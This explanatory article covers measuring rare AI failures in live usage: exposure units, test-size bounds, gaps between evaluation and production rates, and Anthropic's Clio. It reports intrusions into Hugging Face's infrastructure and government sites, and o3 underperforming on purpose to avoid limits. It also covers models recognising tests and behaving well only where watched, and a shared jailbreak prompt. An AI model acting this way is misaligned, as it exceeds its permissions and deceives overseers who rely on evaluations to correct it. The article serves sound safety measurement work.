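# Measuring rare AI failures from live usage data

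## What a tail rate is and how it is counted

Measuring rare AI failures from live usage data means estimating, from real conversations, how often an AI model fails in a particular rare way. The models are large language models, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, which generate text in reply to what a user types. Most replies are harmless, but a chatbot may occasionally tell a person with delusions that the delusions are true. A model working as an agent, which takes actions on a computer as well as talking, may break into a system that nobody asked it to touch. *PosteriorBench* (2026), which tests methods for finding rare behaviours, cites two such cases: OpenAI models broke into the company Hugging Face's infrastructure during a cybersecurity test, and agents on ordinary data-retrieval tasks tried to hack government websites.

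Developers look for such behaviour in production traffic and in offline evaluations. Production traffic is the real requests that users send to a released model, with the model's responses. Telemetry is what a developer measures from that traffic. Engineers often use the word for speed and uptime, but here it covers behaviour. An offline evaluation is a test on chosen or written prompts outside real use. A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests and risks. OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card*, as quoted in *GPT-5s Are Alive*, describes offline evaluation as a run on "a fixed, pre-defined set of messages" and contrasts it with online measurement, which uses a random sample of responses to real traffic.

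A failure rate from an offline evaluation usually doesn't indicate the rate in real use, because developers deliberately choose difficult prompts. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) warns that error rates on its hard prompts "are not representative of average production traffic".

Nobody can read millions of conversations, so researchers use a grader, a model or classifier that labels whether a response shows a given behaviour. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI used a GPT-5 model as the grader for every kind of misbehaviour they tracked. Each grader labelled only the last assistant turn, which is the model's final reply in a conversation, so one event is one final reply labelled as showing the misbehaviour.

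A tail rate is how often a rare, usually severe, behaviour occurs per unit of use, for example per million conversations. In statistics, the tail is the thin end of a distribution. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes rare events as behaviour "far from typical but highly significant" and compares estimating them to older problems, such as estimating the accident rate of commercial aircraft or the prevalence of a rare disease. Rare behaviour is not always severe. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) studies responses that exceed a set length or get stuck repeating themselves, which are mostly a nuisance. In every case, someone has to choose the threshold beyond which a response counts.

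### The exposure unit

A rate is a count divided by the number of exposure units, which may be messages, assistant turns, conversations, users per week, or agent runs. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) defines exposure as "the opportunity for harm to occur". It borrows the idea from epidemiology because a raw count of incidents combines how readily people report them, how much people use the system, and how often a given amount of use goes wrong.

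In one week, a hypothetical chatbot has 10 million conversations with two million people. These conversations contain 100 million messages, half from users and half from the model. 600 of the model's replies contain the false claim that two medicines are safe to take together. The model tends to repeat the mistake when the user asks a follow-up question, so the 600 replies occur in only 200 conversations, with 150 people.

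| Exposure unit | What is counted | Total in the week | Rate per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | 600 dangerous replies | 100 million | 6 |
| Assistant turns | 600 dangerous replies | 50 million | 12 |
| Conversations | 200 with at least one dangerous reply | 10 million | 20 |
| Weekly users | 150 who received at least one | 2 million | 75 |

All four figures describe the same replies, but the largest is more than twelve times the smallest. "Incidents per million interactions" could mean any of them. It could also mean 60, which is the 600 replies divided by the 10 million conversations. A company that wanted to reassure people would report the rate per message, while a critic would report the rate per user, and the arithmetic would be correct in both cases.

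Converting between a rate per turn and a rate per conversation requires knowing both the average length of a conversation and how tightly the events cluster. Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, ran detectors for worrying chatbot behaviour over a set of multi-turn conversations and found that the behaviours persisted across adjacent turns far more often than independent events would. For a given rate per turn, strong clustering lowers the rate per conversation.

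Published figures mix units. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Williams and colleagues give their rates per 100,000 turns, but their example of a failure too rare for their method occurs once every 10 million conversations. With five assistant turns per conversation, as in the invented chatbot, and one bad turn per failure, that would be 0.002 per 100,000 turns.

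With some units, the rate can also change when the model has not. If people split the same exchanges into twice as many conversations, and the dangerous replies still fall in 200 of them, the rate per million conversations drops from 20 to 10. A rate per user depends on the length of the window, since a person has more chances to get a bad reply in a month than in a week. The message is an awkward unit for agents. Williams and colleagues note that a typical agent run can involve hundreds of calls to outside tools, and what matters is often whether the run as a whole went wrong.

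Mengesha and colleagues propose a template that makes these choices explicit by requiring the analyst to name the subject, the opportunity for harm, the event to count and the period. For the invented chatbot, the analyst could ask how many of the conversations in which a user asks about combining medicines contain a dangerous reply each week.

### User situation, model response and harm

That question changes the denominator again. Suppose that 10,000 of the 10 million conversations are about combining medicines, and the model gets 200 of them wrong. It fails in 2% of the conversations where this failure is possible, while the rate over all conversations is still 20 per million. Both figures are useful, the first for judging how well the model handles questions about combining medicines and the second for judging how common the failure is across all usage.

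The user situation is what people bring: here, one conversation in a thousand asks about combining medicines. The model response is how often the model answers badly given that situation, here 2%. Harm is what happens to the person afterwards, for example whether anybody took the two medicines and fell ill. The tail rate of the bad response is the product of the situation and the response:

0.001 × 0.02 = 0.00002, or 20 per million conversations.

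A developer could halve the model's error rate to 1% and see no change in the tail rate, if in the same period twice as many people began to ask about medicines. (Where an agent misbehaves in the middle of ordinary work, the "situation" is simply ordinary use, and its share is close to one.)

User situations can differ greatly from one model to the next. Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, measured users' hostility towards chatbots in arena-style evaluation traffic and found that it varied thirteenfold across models. The variation was far wider in users' first messages, sent before the model had replied, than in later ones. Most of it therefore came from who used each model, so the raw rates did not measure a property of the models themselves.

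The best real illustration of the three-way split is Anthropic's *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. About one in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability in the user, such as an acute crisis, which is a fact about the user's situation. In 0.076%, the grader found that the response had severe potential for "reality distortion", where the model confirms a delusional belief or supplies fabricated information. In 0.048%, there were signs that a distortion had actually taken hold, such as a user acting on a false belief.

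The last figure, 0.048%, also covers conversations with only moderate potential, so dividing it by the figure before it does not show that most severe cases end in harm. The 0.048% is also probably too low because, as Sharma and colleagues point out, a person who acts on bad guidance may never return to the chat to mention it.

This is a general limit of chat logs. Akpinar and colleagues at Microsoft observe that measuring psychological harm takes information "not present in telemetry". They instead count eight behaviours in the model's responses, including claims to be conscious and suggestions that the chatbot is better than human company. Evidence of harm itself has to come from other sources, and Reiter (2026), in *Real-world safety and harms from patient-facing LLMs*, lists incident reports, clinical trials and data from health providers. That evidence is still limited. The *Supplementary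 Report* (2026) on AI chatbots for a Virginia state commission found little evidence at the population level that particular design features cause emotional harm. Live logs therefore show at most the model response and as much of the user situation as the user types out.

Mixing the quantities can badly distort a count. Mengesha and colleagues tried their template on a question about responses, asking in how many conversations about suicide or self-harm a chatbot encouraged the user or failed to discourage them. They searched a public database of news-reported incidents. Both matches for 2024 were individual suicides. The twelve for 2025 included individual cases, safety tests in which researchers had elicited bad responses, and composite stories, one of which relied on an OpenAI statement about numbers of users. The estimated count rose from 2 to between 10,014 and 110,025. They sensibly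 treat such counts only as a lower bound, but the increase is very weak evidence about whether chatbots got worse.

### The chance of at least one event

A tail rate describes all traffic on average. People often want to know something else, namely whether the behaviour will happen at all. If each use has a chance p of producing it, the chance that one use passes without incident is 1 − p. The chance that n independent uses all pass is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one event is

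1 − (1 − p)^n.

When p is one in a million and n is one million, the chance of at least one event is about 63%. The expected number of events, n × p, is exactly 1, but about 37% of such periods have no events, another 37% have one, and the remaining 26% have two or more.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses these same numbers in a footnote and mistakenly equates the chance of at least one harmful output with n × p, which is 1. This shortcut works when n × p is far below 1. With 10,000 uses, both quantities are about 1%, but at a million uses the shortcut overstates the chance. The paper's method doesn't depend on the shortcut, and its wider point still holds because it puts the use of language models at billions of queries a day. At one billion uses, the same p gives a thousand expected events, and a day without any is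 practically impossible. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) refers to "eventual certainties".

The rate matters for failures such as bad advice about medicines, because it determines how many people receive that advice. When a single failure could be catastrophic, the more important number is the chance of it happening at least once.

The formula makes two assumptions that real traffic breaks. The first is that every use has the same p, when in fact prompts differ enormously. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) therefore give each prompt its own elicitation probability, the chance that the prompt produces the behaviour when the model's answer is sampled at random. To find the chance that the behaviour occurs at least once, they multiply together each prompt's chance of not producing it and subtract the product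 from 1. The result can change even if the average elicitation probability doesn't. For a fixed set of a million prompts with an average of one in a million, the result is 63% if every prompt has the same probability, but 100% if one prompt always produces the behaviour and the others never do.

The formula also treats uses as independent. The bunching that Akpinar and colleagues observed has the opposite effect, lowering the chance of seeing a failure in a given number of turns. Suppose dangerous replies occur once per million turns on average, but always three to a conversation. Affected conversations then occur once per three million turns, and the chance of seeing one within a million turns falls from 63% to about 28%. Counting affected conversations rather than single replies removes most of this error, though the same user can still bring the same problem to several conversations.

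### Averages and tail drift

Developers commonly publish an average safety score. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking system card*, for example, uses the share of assistant messages that do not violate its safety policies. Such a score can stay the same even when the tail rate increases several times over.

The invented chatbot produces 50 million assistant turns a week. If 500,000 of them break some safety policy, nearly all in minor ways, and these include the 600 dangerous replies about medicines, the safety score is 0.990. If some months later the dangerous replies have grown tenfold to 6,000 a week, with traffic and everything else unchanged, 505,400 turns break a policy. The score still rounds to 0.990, but the tail rate has risen from 12 to 120 per million turns. If minor violations had also fallen by 5,400, or about 1%, the score would not have changed at all.

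OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 system card* reports scores to three decimal places, such as 0.925 and 0.948, so a change of 108 per million would be lost in the rounding. (Both cards also include estimates on prompts that resemble real traffic, so OpenAI does not rely on the averages alone.) One remedy is to weight violations by severity. If each dangerous reply counted a hundred times as much as a minor one, the total in the invented case would nearly double, which would be easy to notice. But the grader would have to distinguish severe cases from minor ones reliably, and somebody would have to justify the weight of 100. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) instead reports, beside the usual average, how harmful the responses are at successive percentiles up to the 99th. This is better than a single score, but with 700 test prompts the 99th percentile separates off the worst seven, which is still very far from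 one in a million.

Tail drift is a change over time in a model's tail rate, which its average behaviour may not show. If usage and dangerous replies both grow tenfold, more people are at risk, but the tail has not drifted because the rate is unchanged. The exposure unit and grader must be the same at both dates, since changing either can change the figure. A change in the rate counts as drift whatever its cause, and the rate alone doesn't show the cause. A rise from 20 to 200 per million conversations could mean that the model now gets 20% of its medicine questions wrong or that ten times as many people are asking them.

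## The argument that only live traffic can show tail rates

To learn how often a severe failure happens, a developer can run offline evaluations before release or count failures in production traffic afterwards. According to one argument, only the count in production traffic can give the tail rate. The argument has five premises:

1. Severe failures are very rare.
2. Test sets are too small to contain them.
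3. Test prompts do not come from real use.
4. Models recognise tests, and may behave differently in them.
5. Nobody can extrapolate the rate of a rare failure from a small sample.

If all five are true, a developer who runs an offline evaluation will usually see no severe failures, and cannot work out the real rate from any it does see. Production traffic is vast and consists of real requests, so the developer has to count failures there.

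Much of this reasoning comes from researchers who don't accept the conclusion. Jones and colleagues compare evaluation sets of hundreds to thousands of queries with the billions that deployed models process every day. Williams and colleagues criticise traditional evaluations for covering too few uses, relying on distorted prompts and being recognisable as tests. Both groups propose ways to estimate rates before release.

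Jones and colleagues extrapolate from small samples, which the last premise rules out. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, agree that plain sampling is "highly inefficient" for rare failures, but report better estimates when they concentrate the sampling on half-finished responses that look likely to end in failure. The premise about extrapolation is therefore in dispute, but the other four matter either way, because extrapolating from the wrong prompts, or from a model that behaves differently in tests, would also give wrong estimates.

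### How rare severe failures are

Williams and colleagues measured how often GPT-5.4 misbehaved in about 700,000 production conversations from March 2026. In 3,223 of every million turns, the model presented something as true although its own reasoning indicated otherwise. More serious failures were much rarer. The model reinforced or escalated delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs in 52 turns per million, and gave unsafe help with self-harm or suicide in 37.

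Those rates are low, but they are dozens of times higher than one in a million. A failure at one in a million would probably have turned up once or not at all in 700,000 conversations, so nobody could have measured its rate this way. The evidence therefore supports the claim of rarity for failures in the tens per million, but the claim is an assumption for much rarer ones. The assumption is reasonable, since people would have noticed frequent catastrophes without any statistics.

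### What a clean test result shows

Suppose a developer runs 10,000 test prompts and finds no failures. The true failure rate may still be above zero. If it were one per million, the test would have a 99% chance of finding none. At 1,000 per million, that chance falls to about one in 22,000, so finding none practically rules that rate out.

Statisticians usually draw the line at the rate p for which a clean run of n tests would have a 5% chance:

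(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n.

This is the rule of three. For 10,000 clean tests, it gives an upper bound on the failure rate of 3/10,000, or 300 per million, at 95% confidence. At 90% confidence, 2.3 replaces the 3 and the bound falls to 230 per million. *SignalCount* (2026) uses 2.3 for searches that find no matching record.

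The rule also gives the number of tests without a failure that a developer would need to show that the failure rate is below p. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) uses the exact form, n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p). For a rate of one in a million, n is about three million.

*Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites a 1983 medical discussion of this problem by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who warned against treating zero observed events as zero risk. It also notes that safety claims in clinical trials and for products already on the market often rest on the absence of observed adverse events.

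A chatbot that passes 10,000 tests without a failure could still fail in 300 of every million turns, about eight times the rate at which GPT-5.4 gave unsafe help with self-harm. The invented chatbot that gives bad advice about medicines produces 50 million assistant turns a week, so at that rate it would give 15,000 dangerous replies every week.

### Larger test sets

The calculation supports the premise that the test sets developers ordinarily use are too small, but developers could make them much larger. Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries for each dangerous substance they studied. Three million tests would cost money, but a company whose models answer billions of queries a day could run them.

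A developer cannot so easily produce the real distribution of inputs, meaning what people ask, how they word it and how often. Three million clean results on machine-written prompts would put a tight bound on the failure rate for such prompts, but this bound would apply to real users only if their prompts were similar in the ways that affect failure. It is hard to know what those ways are. Angell and colleagues had a language model reword harmful queries in 25 ways while keeping the meaning, and found that the chance of a harmful response could shift by several orders of magnitude. A test could therefore cover the right subject and still give the wrong rate because its prompts are worded differently from those of real users.

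Running the same prompts many times doesn't measure how often a model fails on other prompts. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) collects 9,000 responses per model from 90 prompts, then multiplies the failure rate by the volume of requests in deployment to predict the number of incidents. The repetition gives a good estimate for those 90 prompts, including failures that one attempt would miss. But even if none of the 90 had ever failed, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about 3.3% on the share of all prompts that fail, and that bound would hold only if the 90 were a random sample of real requests.

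Queries in deployment may differ in kind from those in the test, and there will certainly be more of them. Jones and colleagues treat these as separate problems. Their method addresses the larger number of queries and assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. They suggest that data from a beta test could partly satisfy this assumption, but note that it would not account for changes over time.

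### How far test prompts are from real use

OpenAI's system cards report results on a set called Challenging Prompts, which consists of real production prompts that led earlier models to misbehave. Because the prompts are real, one might expect these results to track live rates better than results on invented prompts would. Williams and colleagues give both sets of figures for GPT-5.4:

| Category | Unsafe responses on Challenging Prompts | Production rate |
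|---|---|---|
| Violence | 16.9% | 0.014% |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 0.11% |
| Hate | 5.7% | 0.039% |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 0.011% |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 0.005% |

The test rate is more than 1,200 times the production rate for violence and about 60 times for sexual content, so no single correction factor would turn the first column into the second. The test found none of the failures in the last two rows, although they did occur in production.

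A developer might ask only whether the new model is better or worse than the old one. Williams and colleagues looked at 13 cases in which the production rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between successive GPT-5-series models. Challenging Prompts gave the right direction in seven of them, about what chance would give. In three of the six misses, all concerning extremism, neither model had failed on the test. In another, the share of unsafe responses about violent wrongdoing on the test rose from 1.8% to 4.1% between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, while the live rate fell from 352 to 197 per million turns.

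Challenging Prompts remain useful for finding weaknesses. The premise that test prompts don't come from real use is accurate for most evaluations today, but developers could build tests that do use real prompts. A developer with an older model in service can replay that model's past conversations through a new one, as Williams and colleagues do. This isn't possible for a first product or for a feature that nobody has used yet.

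### Whether models recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or not, that someone is testing it. Williams and colleagues measured it in GPT-5.2 using transcripts from production conversations and traditional evaluations. Some of the evaluations tested capabilities, such as coding and mathematics. Others tested alignment, or whether a model behaves as its developer intends, for example whether it deceives its overseers or cheats on an impossible task.

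They then took three measurements. First, a separate copy of GPT-5.2 classified each transcript as a test or real use. Second, a monitor searched the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, for statements that it was in an alignment test. Third, they measured metagaming, which Schoen and Nitishinskaya at OpenAI define in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) as reasoning about grading or oversight that is not part of the task's scenario. A model that reasons about whether hidden checks will run on its code is metagaming, even if it reaches no conclusion about whether it is in a test.

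| Measurement | Traditional tests | Production |
|---|---|---|
| Detector calls the transcript a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| Model states that it is in an alignment test | 1.20–26.80% of alignment tests; none found in capability tests | 0.018% |
| Metagaming | 61.87–76.03% of alignment tests; down to 0.84% in capability tests | 0.12% |

The detector's near-perfect score is partly due to how artificial these tests look. Its reasoning cited obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named "solution.py". Many of the production conversations it misclassified as tests involved users trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with school assignments.

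On more varied material, models recognize tests well but far from perfectly. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) had 12 models judge transcripts from a wide mix of tests and real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. A score of 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* examined models' internal activations instead of their answers and found that the usual methods of reading awareness from activations respond overwhelmingly to the standard layout of benchmarks and fail on free-form prompts.

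It also seems possible to write safety tests that stand out less. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often the Beam model mentions being in a test during safety evaluations with how often it does so on deployment prompts. The rates were similar, except in an evaluation of jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to bypass a model's safeguards.

Counting such remarks can mislead, however, because a model may recognise a test and not mention it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites results from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. When the institute asked Claude models after an interaction whether it had been a test, Opus 4.5 detected 12.5% of tests and its successor Opus 4.6 detected 45.5%. Yet the rate at which the models mentioned being tested without being asked fell from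 11.0% to 2.3%, which on its own would have suggested that awareness had dropped.

Researchers have no dependable way to detect this silent recognition. Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to print a particular symbol whenever it recognised a test, without mentioning this in its reasoning. None of the three families of methods they tried could reliably predict the symbol from the model's internal activations. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found that, in six open models, an internal signal separating tests from real use barely correlated with what the models wrote about being tested. Asking a model afterwards is also unreliable, because the question may prompt a thought the model did not have while working.

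### Whether recognition changes behaviour

None of the three measurements on GPT-5.2 shows how much its behaviour changed because it recognised it was being tested. The detector was a separate copy answering a direct question, so its score shows only that the information was available. Statements in the reasoning are closer to the model's decision, and Williams and colleagues' monitors judged that these statements influenced decisions more often in alignment tests than in replayed conversations. But that judgement is another model's interpretation of the text. To measure the effect, researchers have to change the model's awareness of being tested and see whether its behaviour changes.

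Some experiments of this kind do find an effect. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes how Anthropic researchers suppressed internal features of Claude Sonnet 4.5 associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned being tested less and misbehaved more. *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3* summarises work by the company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute, which found that when open models show awareness of being tested in their reasoning, this awareness inflates their measured safety.

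Other work finds that awareness of being tested has little effect on behavior. Donnelly and colleagues cite Knecht and colleagues (2026), who added or removed statements of awareness in the reasoning of open models and found at most small effects on the answers. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites Sheshadri and colleagues (2025), who found a compliance gap above 1% in only five of 25 models. The compliance gap is roughly the difference between how often a model complies with requests when it believes its answers are being observed and how often it complies when it doesn't. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports only a weak link between detecting a test and behaving differently in it.

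A model that recognizes a test may behave better or worse as a result. People usually worry that it will behave well because it knows someone is watching, but Li and colleagues point out that it may also behave badly because it can tell that a simulated action has no consequences. Schoen and Nitishinskaya's study of OpenAI's o3 included a test of whether the model would deliberately underperform when a high score would lead to limits on its abilities. Between a late stage of training and the released model, metagaming in this test rose from 23.5% to 54.5% of samples, and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.

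A model's behaviour may also depend on what it thinks a test is for. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* found that one open model, Qwen3-32B, complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning treated them as a test of ability than when it treated them as a test of safety. Unrealistic tests can also make a model look worse than it is. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) cites an audit of Google's Gemini agents in which measured sabotage fell to nearly zero once the auditors made the environments more realistic and nudged the agents less towards misbehaviour.

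Because models often recognise tests, developers have good reason to distrust failure rates from alignment tests. But they can't infer from this whether a rate is too high or too low, so they have no obvious correction to apply. Production traffic has far less of this problem, but is not free of it. Schoen and Nitishinskaya warn that a model might behave well only where it believes someone is monitoring it. If such a model correctly guessed which conversations its developer does not log, telemetry would miss its worst behaviour.

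### Live measurement is usually a sample too

Most live measurement shares the weakness of small test sets, because developers often grade only a sample of their traffic. OpenAI's search for new kinds of failure in GPT-5.4 shows how much a sample can miss. Before looking at the production data, Williams and colleagues publicly preregistered a prediction that no new type of misaligned behaviour would occur in ChatGPT traffic at or above a certain rate. They had to set that rate high enough for their sample to reveal such a behaviour if it existed.

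They worked with a sample of about 700,000 and assumed that their audit would always notice a new type that appeared at least ten times. They also assumed that there were at most ten new types, and accepted a 5% chance of missing any of them. Dividing the 5% equally allows a 0.5% chance of missing each type. The threshold is then the rate at which a type has only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. For a rare event, this requires an expected count of about 20:

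20 / 700,000 ≈ 0.0000286, or about 2.9 per 100,000.

For the same sample, the rule of three would give a bound of about 4 per million, but that bound is for one known type of failure that a single occurrence can reveal. Looking for several unknown types, each of which must appear ten times, raises the threshold almost sevenfold, to 29 per million.

The audit found no new type of failure, but it would most likely have missed one that occurred at a rate of 10 per million, since the sample would contain only about seven cases. That rate would mean 500 bad replies a week in the invented chatbot's traffic. A once-in-10-million failure, which is too rare for Williams and colleagues' simulations, would very probably be missing from a live sample of this size too.

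Detecting a change in a tail rate takes even more data than detecting the failure. Suppose a developer compares two periods with equal numbers of conversations, and the tail rate doubles between them. If the expected number of failures is λ in the earlier period, it is 2λ in the later one. For independent rare events, the logarithm of a count has a variance of about one divided by the expected count. The logarithm of the ratio between the two counts therefore has a standard error of

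√(1/λ + 1/(2λ)) = √(1.5/λ).

A two-sided 5% test, which raises a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed, requires the result to lie 1.96 standard errors from zero. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real doubling (80% power), the true value must lie a further 0.84 standard errors out, making 2.80 in total. The logarithm of 2 is 0.693, so

0.693 = 2.80 × √(1.5/λ), which gives λ = 1.5 × (2.80 / 0.693)² ≈ 24.5.

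The developer therefore needs to observe roughly 25 failures before the change and 50 after it. At an initial rate of one failure per million conversations, that takes about 25 million conversations in each period. By the same calculation, detecting a smaller rise of 50% takes about 80 failures before and 120 after. These are minimum figures, because failures that cluster among a few users provide less information than independent ones.

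The invented chatbot has 10 million conversations a week. Its developer could gather 25 million in two and a half weeks by grading every one. With a 1% sample, it would need 250 weeks, or nearly five years, for each period, and would have replaced the model several times by then. A doubling would be much easier to detect at the rate of 37 per million that OpenAI measured for unsafe help with self-harm, where two samples of 700,000 turns would be just about enough.

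Live traffic has the right distribution of inputs, but a developer will find enough one-in-a-million failures only by screening all or most of it. That requires a grader that uses little enough compute to run on millions of conversations a week and is accurate enough that its false alarms don't far outnumber the few real failures. The developer also has to wait for the failures to happen, and by the time it can show that the rate has doubled, about 75 of them will have reached users.

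## How developers measure live usage

Developers study production traffic in three main ways. Clustering groups similar conversations so that analysts can notice uses and problems nobody predicted. A graded random sample estimates how often a known kind of failure occurs. Abuse monitoring finds accounts that the developer may want to warn or ban. Only the graded sample gives a tail rate, although people often quote numbers from abuse monitoring as if they were rates.

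### Clustering conversations with Clio

Anthropic built a clustering system called Clio to study how people use Claude. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al.) argues that tests before release can only cover problems that somebody thought to look for. The system starts from the conversations instead, and Claude models do nearly all of the reading.

A run begins with a set of conversations, usually a random sample. Analysts can narrow the set with a screener, a model that answers one yes-or-no question about each conversation. Before the 2024 US election, analysts used a screener to select conversations related in any way to US politics or voting.

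Clio then extracts facets, which are attributes of a conversation. A simple program can compute some of them, such as the number of turns. For others, such as what the user wanted, a small model (Claude 3 Haiku in the published version) reads the conversation and answers a fixed question in at most two sentences.

Another model turns each of these summaries into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that represents its meaning. Summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers. Clio groups the embeddings with an algorithm called k-means, which starts with k provisional centres and assigns every embedding to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average position of its members and repeats both steps until the groups settle. Each step reduces the total squared distance between the embeddings and their centres, or leaves it unchanged:

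Σ ‖xᵢ − μᵢ‖²

Here xᵢ is the embedding of conversation i and μᵢ is the centre of the cluster that contains it. The analyst has to choose k, the number of clusters, in advance, and it can be many thousands for large datasets. Anthropic keeps the exact values secret because an abuser could use them to work out how much coordinated traffic would go unnoticed.

A larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then reads 50 summaries from each cluster and 50 similar ones from outside it, and writes a short name and description that distinguish the cluster from those outside summaries.

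Thousands of clusters are too many to browse, so Clio arranges them in a hierarchy. Claude takes about 40 similar clusters at a time and proposes broader categories for them. It merges duplicate categories, assigns each cluster to the category that fits best, and renames the categories to match their contents. Clio repeats this until only a few categories remain at the top. Analysts can explore the result as a tree or a map and colour it by another facet, such as language or the share of requests that Claude refused.

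Tamkin and colleagues illustrate the levels with a public conversation in which a user asked how to reduce the load on a graphics processor while training a language model. Clio placed it with other requests for technical guidance on language models at the lowest level, under machine learning at the middle level, and under "Explain concepts and solve problems across diverse fields" at the top. An analyst would learn almost nothing about the conversation from the top level alone.

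Analysts' findings also depend on the facet they cluster by. Suppose the developer of the invented chatbot ran Clio on one million of its 10 million weekly conversations and clustered them by what the user asked for. The sample would include about 1,000 conversations about combining medicines, which might well form a cluster. About 20 of them would contain a dangerous reply, but their summaries would look like those of the other 980, because this facet records the request and not the quality of the answer. The developer would learn that people ask about combining medicines but would still need a grader to find out how often the model answers wrongly.

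### Clio's privacy layers

About 10% of the raw conversations that Tamkin and colleagues checked contained information that could identify a person, a small group or an organisation. Clio has four layers of protection against showing such information to analysts:

1. The model that summarises conversations has instructions to leave out private details, including all proper nouns.
2. Clio discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. One person with hundreds of similar conversations therefore can't form a visible cluster.
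3. The model that describes the clusters also has instructions to leave out private information.
4. An auditor model reads the descriptions and removes any cluster that still contains private information.

The minimum cluster size also hides rare events, since a failure that affects only a few people may never form a large enough cluster.

Clio has no formal privacy guarantee such as differential privacy, which puts a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can affect the output. Tamkin and colleagues explain that such guarantees are difficult to apply to free text, so they tested the privacy layers empirically. In an analysis of 5,000 conversations, about 10% of the conversations contained private information, compared with about 1.5% of the model's summaries. The auditor found none in the final cluster descriptions.

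This is good evidence that the layers remove most private details, but the last result covers far fewer clusters than conversations. At 100 conversations per cluster, which Tamkin and colleagues assume in their cost estimate, 5,000 conversations would make only 50 clusters. By the rule of three, even if all 50 were clean, private details could still appear in up to about 6% of clusters. The researchers also evaluated Clio with the same auditor that they use in its fourth layer, so it could miss the same details both times. They did test the auditor separately on 1,237 deliberately hard examples, and it judged 98% of them correctly.

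### Accuracy and cost

To test whether Clio finds the right topics, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude write 19,476 artificial chats on 20 known topics in 15 languages. Clio summarised and clustered the chats without access to the topics, then matched each cluster to one of the 20. It put 94% of the chats under the correct topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a similar set about harmful subjects, accuracy fell to 84%. The researchers think this is partly because Claude was evasive when writing harmful chats and partly because some categories overlapped.

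Reviewers also checked 200 of Clio's summaries of real conversations by hand and judged 96% of them accurate. When a summary was wrong, it was usually because the model had left out some of the subjects in a long conversation.

These results support using Clio to study common uses. In the artificial test, however, each topic made up about 5% of the chats on average, 2,500 times the rate of the bad advice about medicines. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is "not useful" for identifying rare patterns, such as a single case of extreme misuse, and that it can't prove a behaviour is absent.

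Clio was cheap to run even in 2024. Tamkin and colleagues estimated a cost of $48.81 per 100,000 conversations, including $45 for the small model to read and summarise them. At that price, running Clio on all 10 million of the invented chatbot's weekly conversations would cost less than $5,000, so a large developer can afford to have a small model read every ordinary conversation.

The estimate assumes an average conversation of 1,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process. Agent runs can be much longer. If they averaged 100,000 tokens, reading 10 million runs at the same price would cost about $250,000. A more capable grader would also cost more. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, cost twelve times as much per token as the small model.

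### Clio in safety work

Anthropic runs Clio differently when it looks for abuse. It drops the minimum cluster sizes and the auditor, and a small number of authorised staff can link the results to individual accounts. The company's help page, Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, calls this "a different version of Clio" from the one used for research. (In late 2025, the page still described both versions as in use.)

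Tamkin and colleagues give three examples of what these runs found. In one, many accounts were asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but an investigation showed that the accounts were working together to abuse the service. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024), a blog post published with the paper, reports a similar discovery from late September 2024, a network of automated accounts producing search-engine spam.

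In another case, many accounts used the same complex prompt to draw Claude into sexually explicit role-play. Clio also revealed accounts reselling access to Claude. Each time, authorised staff investigated before Anthropic removed the accounts, because the company doesn't automatically ban anyone based on a Clio cluster.

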